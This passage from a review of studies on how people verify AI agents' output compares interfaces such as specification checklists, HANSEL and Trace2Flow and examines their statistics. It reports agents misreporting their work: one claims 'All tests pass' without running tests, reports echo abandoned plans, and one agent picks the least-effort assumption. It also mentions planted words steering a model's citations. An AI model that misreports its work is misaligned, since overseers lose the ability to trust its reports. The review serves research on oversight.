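No group in this study saw only the final answers, so we can't tell whether seeing the steps helped. But a detailed trace and several ways to intervene did not prevent most of the errors in the aquarium task.

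### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was verbose, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays by hand and tested them in a second study. Eight of its participants had also taken part in the first.

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
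- The citation display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that link to evidence.
- The specification display has a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet and a list of assumptions that affected it, such as that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

In all three displays, participants could click an item to open screenshots with the relevant part highlighted. They could also view the full trace. They reviewed finished runs and answered "Yes", "No" or "Insufficient information to confirm" when asked whether the output was correct.

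| Display | Correct judgements of wrong outputs | Correct judgements of right outputs | Average time | Times participants consulted the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 390 s | 4 |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 390 s | 2 |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 525 s | 8 |

The specification display looks best, but each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, and some errors were probably easier to suspect than others. One wrong output in the specification set was that no gym within 200 meters of Manhattan's Tompkins Square Park offers classes before 7 a.m., which someone who knows New York might doubt without any display. One in the flowchart set was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which few people would recognize as wrong.

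The grading wasn't balanced either, because "insufficient information" counted as a correct judgement for both wrong outputs in the citation set but for only one of the two in each of the other sets. The sample was also small. If the judgements were independent, the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification would have a standard error of about 14 points. Participants also spent more time with the specification, which could explain some of its advantage.

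### A reasonable process as grounds for trust

Participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative than the scores. Six of the 12 accepted a wrong output because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The presence of evidence reassured four, including one who wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

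Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a summary of the process shows readers a sensible approach while hiding mistakes in how the agent carried it out. Readers then take the sensible approach as a reason to trust the answer. Bayes' rule shows how weak this reason can be:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{reasonable})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reasonable})} = \frac{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

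Suppose half of an agent's outputs are right, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process then raises the probability that the output is right only from 50% to about 53% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85)). In the labor-market example, looking up the two states' unemployment rates and comparing them looks reasonable whether or not the rates are comparable.

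*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts. It reports that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and that most participants in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans even when they could edit them.

Still, the second Microsoft study is limited evidence for the mechanism. The researchers didn't vary how reasonable a process looked, and participants also cited a reasonable process when they accepted right answers. Some may have decided to accept an answer first and found a reason afterwards.

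A larger experiment partly supports the idea. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked 125 people to judge an AI model's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants were not expected to be able to check them. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation.

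| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

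The participants' ratings fit the proposed mechanism better. When people found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. However, people rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may have made them more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

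Shortening the reasoning may not make it less persuasive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. They agreed with it in 77.3% of cases when shown no reasoning, 81.3% when shown brief reasoning and 81.7% when shown extensive reasoning.

### The new interface against the standard trace

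For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a new interface. It marks each requirement with a green check mark if the agent met it, a yellow question mark if that is unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicts it. Each requirement and assumption links to the relevant text and screenshots, and readers can open the original websites.

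Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs by Magentic-UI, which now used GPT-5. They saw four runs in the new interface and four in a copy of the standard trace, and two outputs in each set of four were wrong. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface, so this comparison avoids the second study's problem with unequal tasks. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each run. They said whether the output was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

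Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as effect sizes, which express a difference between two averages relative to how much the individual values vary. They use Hedges' $g$:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{standard}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\bar{x}$ terms are the averages for each interface, $s$ is a standard deviation that combines the two conditions, and $J$ is a correction for small samples. For example, people who missed an error had an average confidence of 4.82 with the new interface and 3.64 with the standard trace. With a standard deviation of 1.34 and a correction of 0.96, the effect size is

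$$g = 0.96 \times \frac{4.82 - 3.64}{1.34} \approx 0.85.$$

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 95% interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
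| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all judgements | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors caught | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right outputs accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The interval for accuracy is wide enough to include both a medium-sized harm and a large benefit. Participants judged 35 of 48 outputs correctly with the standard trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The average confidence ratings imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, and that the difference came from two right outputs they rejected when using the standard trace.

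Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also conclude that people found errors faster with the new interface. The average difference was 41 seconds, but its interval includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

The result for confidence is the strongest of the seven, but its interval only just excludes zero. The calculation also treats the 22 missed errors as independent, although they came from at most 12 people. Some people are generally more confident than others, so accounting for this could well produce an interval that includes zero.

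With the standard trace, people who accepted an output were much more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, their average confidence was about the same whether the output was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82). If the effect is real, an organization that asked for a second opinion only on low-confidence approvals would catch some errors with the standard trace, but would do no better than choosing approvals at random with the new interface.

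Participants caught some errors. Half of all the outputs were wrong, compared with about a third of those they accepted. But everyone had the full trace and could use the web, and many participants did the task themselves, so the study can't show how much seeing the agent's steps helped. Redoing the task could also have hidden a difference between the two interfaces, and several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

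Another study, on programming, found the same combination of missed errors and high confidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but participants had been told that these covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

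Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. Seeing such a failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

### Check marks copied from the agent's claims

The check marks in the third study were not always accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed them by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green check mark. Participants therefore saw declared state that didn't match what the agent had done, and saw it as a check mark, which is more authoritative than a sentence in the middle of a long trace.

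The researchers suggest that these false check marks may have contributed to participants' misplaced confidence. One participant had doubts about the marks, saying of the system, "it just seems like it's 100% confident". Copying the agent's claims was realistic, since a program that summarizes a trace without checking it would repeat the same false statements. But the study didn't test how well people do with an accurate checklist. An experimenter could test this by showing one group the copied marks and another group marks that someone had verified.

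An automatic system might struggle to verify the check marks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had never run a test. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. In this sample, the model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that had no support in the log. A similar model used to verify the check marks would probably approve many false claims.

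Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when the agent had departed from its plan, its report resembled the plan more closely relative to what the agent actually did. This would be a problem for readers who look for a reasonable process, because the report would look most like the plan when the plan was least relevant to what the agent did. But part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log.

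The lists of assumptions were also handmade, and a commercial product would have to generate them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can do something similar. Eight models read 100 real coding sessions, each up to the point where the user objected to a choice the agent had made, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The models tried to identify the choice that the user should check. The best average score for matching the reference description was 0.52 out of 1. This may understate the models' ability a little, since a model could have identified a different choice that also deserved attention. Even so, automatic lists would probably omit assumptions that a careful researcher would include.

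### How the process and the assumptions helped

Removing the process from the display also caused problems. In the second study, one participant complained that the specification left the context "very torn apart", and participants went back to the full trace most often when using the specification. Another participant found the citation display hard to check because it could show the agent's steps out of order. An early error can make everything after it unreliable, but readers can't see this without knowing the order.

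Seeing the process also helped some people catch errors. One task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this.

Six participants in the second study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, one participant liked being able to see that the agent had considered only the most common of several dog breeds, which would have taken a lot of reading to find in the standard trace. Two others suspected that something was missing when a list contained few or no assumptions.

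Participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday life than in the study, where each question had one official answer. For example, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it looked up the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. For the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The agent seems to have chosen whichever assumption required the least work. Either could be right, so an auditor who doesn't know where the family lives can't tell whether the answer is wrong, but the family could correct a wrong assumption immediately if they saw it.

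The displays were less helpful for judging whether the agent had searched widely enough. Every participant in the third study thought the agent hadn't been thorough on at least one task. One was "sort of trusting" that its search was complete, but added, "I can't really check that." A participant in the second study worried that citations lead readers to the same sources the agent used, when other sources might disagree. None of the displays listed searches the agent had proposed but never run, so the studies did not test the kind of record that would be most useful for finding omissions.

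Several participants valued the links to the original websites, and *HANSEL* (2026) tests an interface built around such evidence. Showing sources may also make people more critical than showing an explanation does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They relied on the answers more when they also saw an AI-written explanation, and less when they saw the most relevant passages from the document. But for lists and summaries, which make up most of a research report, people were slightly less accurate with either kind of help than with the document alone.

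## HANSEL: showing the evidence pages instead of the full log

People often give an agent a task so that they can do something else while it runs, which means they have to check its work afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers and found that they reviewed the agent's work after the run, and also set controls in advance, planned with the agent and monitored it.

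*HANSEL* (June 2026) presents a system that picks out the few web pages relevant to an agent's answer and reopens them in a live browser, with the agent's searches and filters already applied. The researchers tested it on short web tasks, such as finding an apartment, not on research reports.

### Choosing and reopening the pages

HANSEL takes the log of a finished run and groups consecutive steps at the same web address into one page visit. GPT-5.4 then reads the user's request, the agent's answer and the whole log, and picks the visits someone would need to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. It also copies the exact words that deserve attention on each page. The interface repeats the agent's recorded clicks, scrolling and filter settings on each chosen page, and highlights the copied words in red.

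One request was for the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student. The agent set the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a separate city. An ordinary source link might open the site's default page, and the user would have to set up the search again. In HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location, change it to Detroit and keep the other settings.

Live pages also have a drawback, because they show a site as it is now. If a state agency had revised its unemployment table since the run, the user would see the new figures instead of the ones the agent read.

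### How much of a run a checker needs

Two researchers went through 96 runs and marked the steps someone would need to trace or verify the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 (25%) were needed. It had 5.2 page visits, of which 2.2 (42%) were needed. Most of the other steps loaded home pages, scrolled, failed or belonged to searches the agent abandoned.

The 25% figure depends on the researchers' definition of a necessary step, which excludes steps that explored information the agent didn't use in its answer. If the agent in the labor-market example opened Oregon's table of adjusted rates and ignored it, that step would count as unnecessary, even though it exposes the mistake. So a quarter of the steps may be enough to see how the agent reached its answer, but checking whether its approach was right can take more.

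The share may also differ for other agents, because better agents may waste fewer steps. The runs came from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which completed about 40% of their benchmark tasks. Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists several newer agents at 90% or more on the benchmark that supplied most of the runs, although their scores come from different grading methods.

GPT-5.4 picked 227 of the 497 page visits in these runs, and the annotators had picked 211. The published scores imply that 182 visits were on both lists:

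$$\text{precision} = \frac{182}{227} \approx 80.2\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{182}{211} \approx 86.3\%$$

The model therefore missed 29 necessary visits. If each missed visit came from a different run, 30% of the runs would have lacked a page that the user needed. Of the 532 passages the model selected for highlighting, 84% were visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the others were reasoning that the model had mistaken for page content.

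These scores measure how well the model reproduced the annotators' choices, and the model's instructions closely follow the annotators' definition. The model is also told that evidence "does not need to establish that the final answer is correct". High scores therefore don't show that the chosen pages are enough to catch an error, and only a test with users could show that.

### Faster checks, with no clear gain in accuracy

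Fourteen people each checked eight finished runs, four with HANSEL and four with a standard chat interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also offered the step-by-step log. The agent's answer was wrong in half the runs. Participants had five minutes to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or replacing it, and could search the web themselves.

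| Measure | Standard interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct submissions, all runs | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct submissions, agent right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct submissions, agent wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant and about as large when the researchers included incorrect submissions. The difference in accuracy was not significant. When the agent was wrong, HANSEL users submitted two more correct answers than users of the standard interface, a difference of 7 percentage points. If the submissions were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 points, so HANSEL could plausibly make people much better or somewhat worse at answering correctly when the agent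 is wrong.

Someone who saw that the agent was wrong but couldn't find the right answer in five minutes would count as having failed, so these figures don't quite measure how often people noticed errors.

Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and didn't examine whether those actions were correct. Some people in the Magentic-UI studies similarly trusted a process that looked reasonable.

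Screen recordings of the correct submissions show that people using the standard interface often spent their time redoing the task. In 10 of 42 cases they went straight to their own browser, and in others they switched between the log and the browser to repeat the agent's steps. One participant reproduced the agent's sorting and filtering settings one by one. With HANSEL, people started from the selected pages in 44 of 46 cases and finished 23 checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the standard interface.

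HANSEL users also opened the full log only 5 times in 46 checks, while users of the standard interface opened it 33 times in 42. Keeping the log available is therefore a weak safeguard against a missing page, because people who see a selection of pages rarely open the log.

HANSEL combines selection, live pages and highlighting, so its study can't show which of them helped. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested highlighting more directly. In that study, 92 students checked an agent's work using a browser extension, with its highlights and links to evidence either on or off. Accuracy rose from 65% to 77% with them on, a statistically significant gain. When the agent's answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, and checking took about the same time.

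Nguyen and colleagues also report that the average time over all tasks fell from 73 to 67 seconds with highlights. But their averages for each of the two types of task are all 74 seconds or more, with and without highlights, so the overall figures can't come from the same data. The evidence that highlighting improves accuracy is better than the evidence that it saves time.

### What the selection can miss

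GPT-5.4 judges from the log which pages fit the answer, and the researchers didn't change any page to see whether the answer would change. The method therefore can't establish that the agent "actually relied on" the selected pages, as *HANSEL* says it did.

A page that closely matches an answer can still be the wrong evidence for it. Khan and Bhuyan tested this by planting words from a model's answer in another document. In one case, four planted words were enough to make the model cite the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, instead of an article about Heath Ledger, for the fact that Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. A second model that searches a log for pages matching the answer might make similar mistakes.

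HANSEL can reveal that an agent looked nothing up. When asked for the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent wrote that it was "Answering using domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, which should make a user suspicious. But it wouldn't expose an agent that remembered a bar and then opened the bar's website.

Omissions are harder to notice. GPT-5.4 is instructed to drop failed and abandoned branches, which could include a search the agent should have continued. A source the agent never opened can't appear. Live pages partly make up for this, since a restored list of apartments also shows the ones the agent passed over. But they wouldn't show a search the agent planned and never ran.

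In open-ended research, the directions an agent abandoned may matter as much as its answer. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that keeps them visible by drawing a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one with this interface and one with an ordinary chat log and file viewer. The average run took 84 minutes, with 22 options deferred and 6 ruled out.

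The chat log contained the same abandoned directions, but participants often struggled to find them there. With the tree, eight participants treated those directions as options they could return to. One person who used Atlas for another week had thought, based on a chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. However, Suh and colleagues measured how well participants felt they understood the runs, not how many errors they caught.

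### Drawing the whole process as a workflow

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a diagram of the whole process helps people find errors. Their system, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into such a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and the lines show which operations use the results of others. Users can open a box to inspect its inputs and outputs, change its settings and run it again.

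To build the graph, the program matches the agent's tool calls to a catalogue of operations, and a language model determines how to connect the operations. The program then checks that the connections are technically valid, but valid connections may still not match what the agent did.

Twenty regular users of AI agents each reviewed two or three recorded runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task correctly. The tasks were office work, such as screening job applicants, rather than deep research. Participants could always see the prompt, the agent's progress and its output, and in half of the 46 sessions they could also see the graph. They judged 15 of 23 runs correctly with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

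| Error in the run | Origin | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | Agent | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant news articles went to the wrong destinations | Prompt | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent made no separate list of non-fiction books | Prompt | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews as if they were new | Agent | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

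The graph helped most with errors that changed its shape. In the book task, one participant noticed that the graph had branches for the first and second sheets but none for the third. The graph helped little with the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right operation but misjudged what it read. A graph would probably help just as little in exposing the mismatch between the two unemployment rates.

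Participants also did best on runs where the prompt was at fault and the agent had followed it. Those with the graph judged 10 of 11 of these runs correctly, but only 5 of 12 where the agent had made the mistake. Those without the graph judged 5 of 12 and 2 of 11 correctly, respectively.

The graph improved participants' understanding, since they recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with it and 78% without it. But every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected all of them would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the graph also leads people to reject correct work.

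Accuracy also varied with what participants checked. In the ten sessions where participants checked only the output, they were right once. One compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". The two who checked only the graph were both wrong. When participants compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output or rerunning an operation, they were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may have been more careful or already suspicious.

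### Using the process again

After each review, participants did a similar task with a limited change, such as screening the same applicants for a different job. Participants using the graph edited and reran it, while the others wrote a new prompt and could copy from the old one. Participants succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with a prompt, a difference that wasn't significant. The task took an average of 6 minutes 12 seconds with the graph and 5 minutes 24 seconds with a prompt, but this difference could also be due to chance.

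Nine participants preferred editing the graph, six preferred editing the prompt, and five said it depended on the task. The graph made small changes easier to locate and test. Participants who favored prompts often found the graph unfamiliar, and some found it tedious for larger changes. Only one of the six would still have chosen a prompt if they had to write it from scratch.

Checking the graph matters more when the program will be reused. If someone overlooks a missing connection in the graph and then runs the program on next month's customer reviews, it will repeat the agent's mistake.
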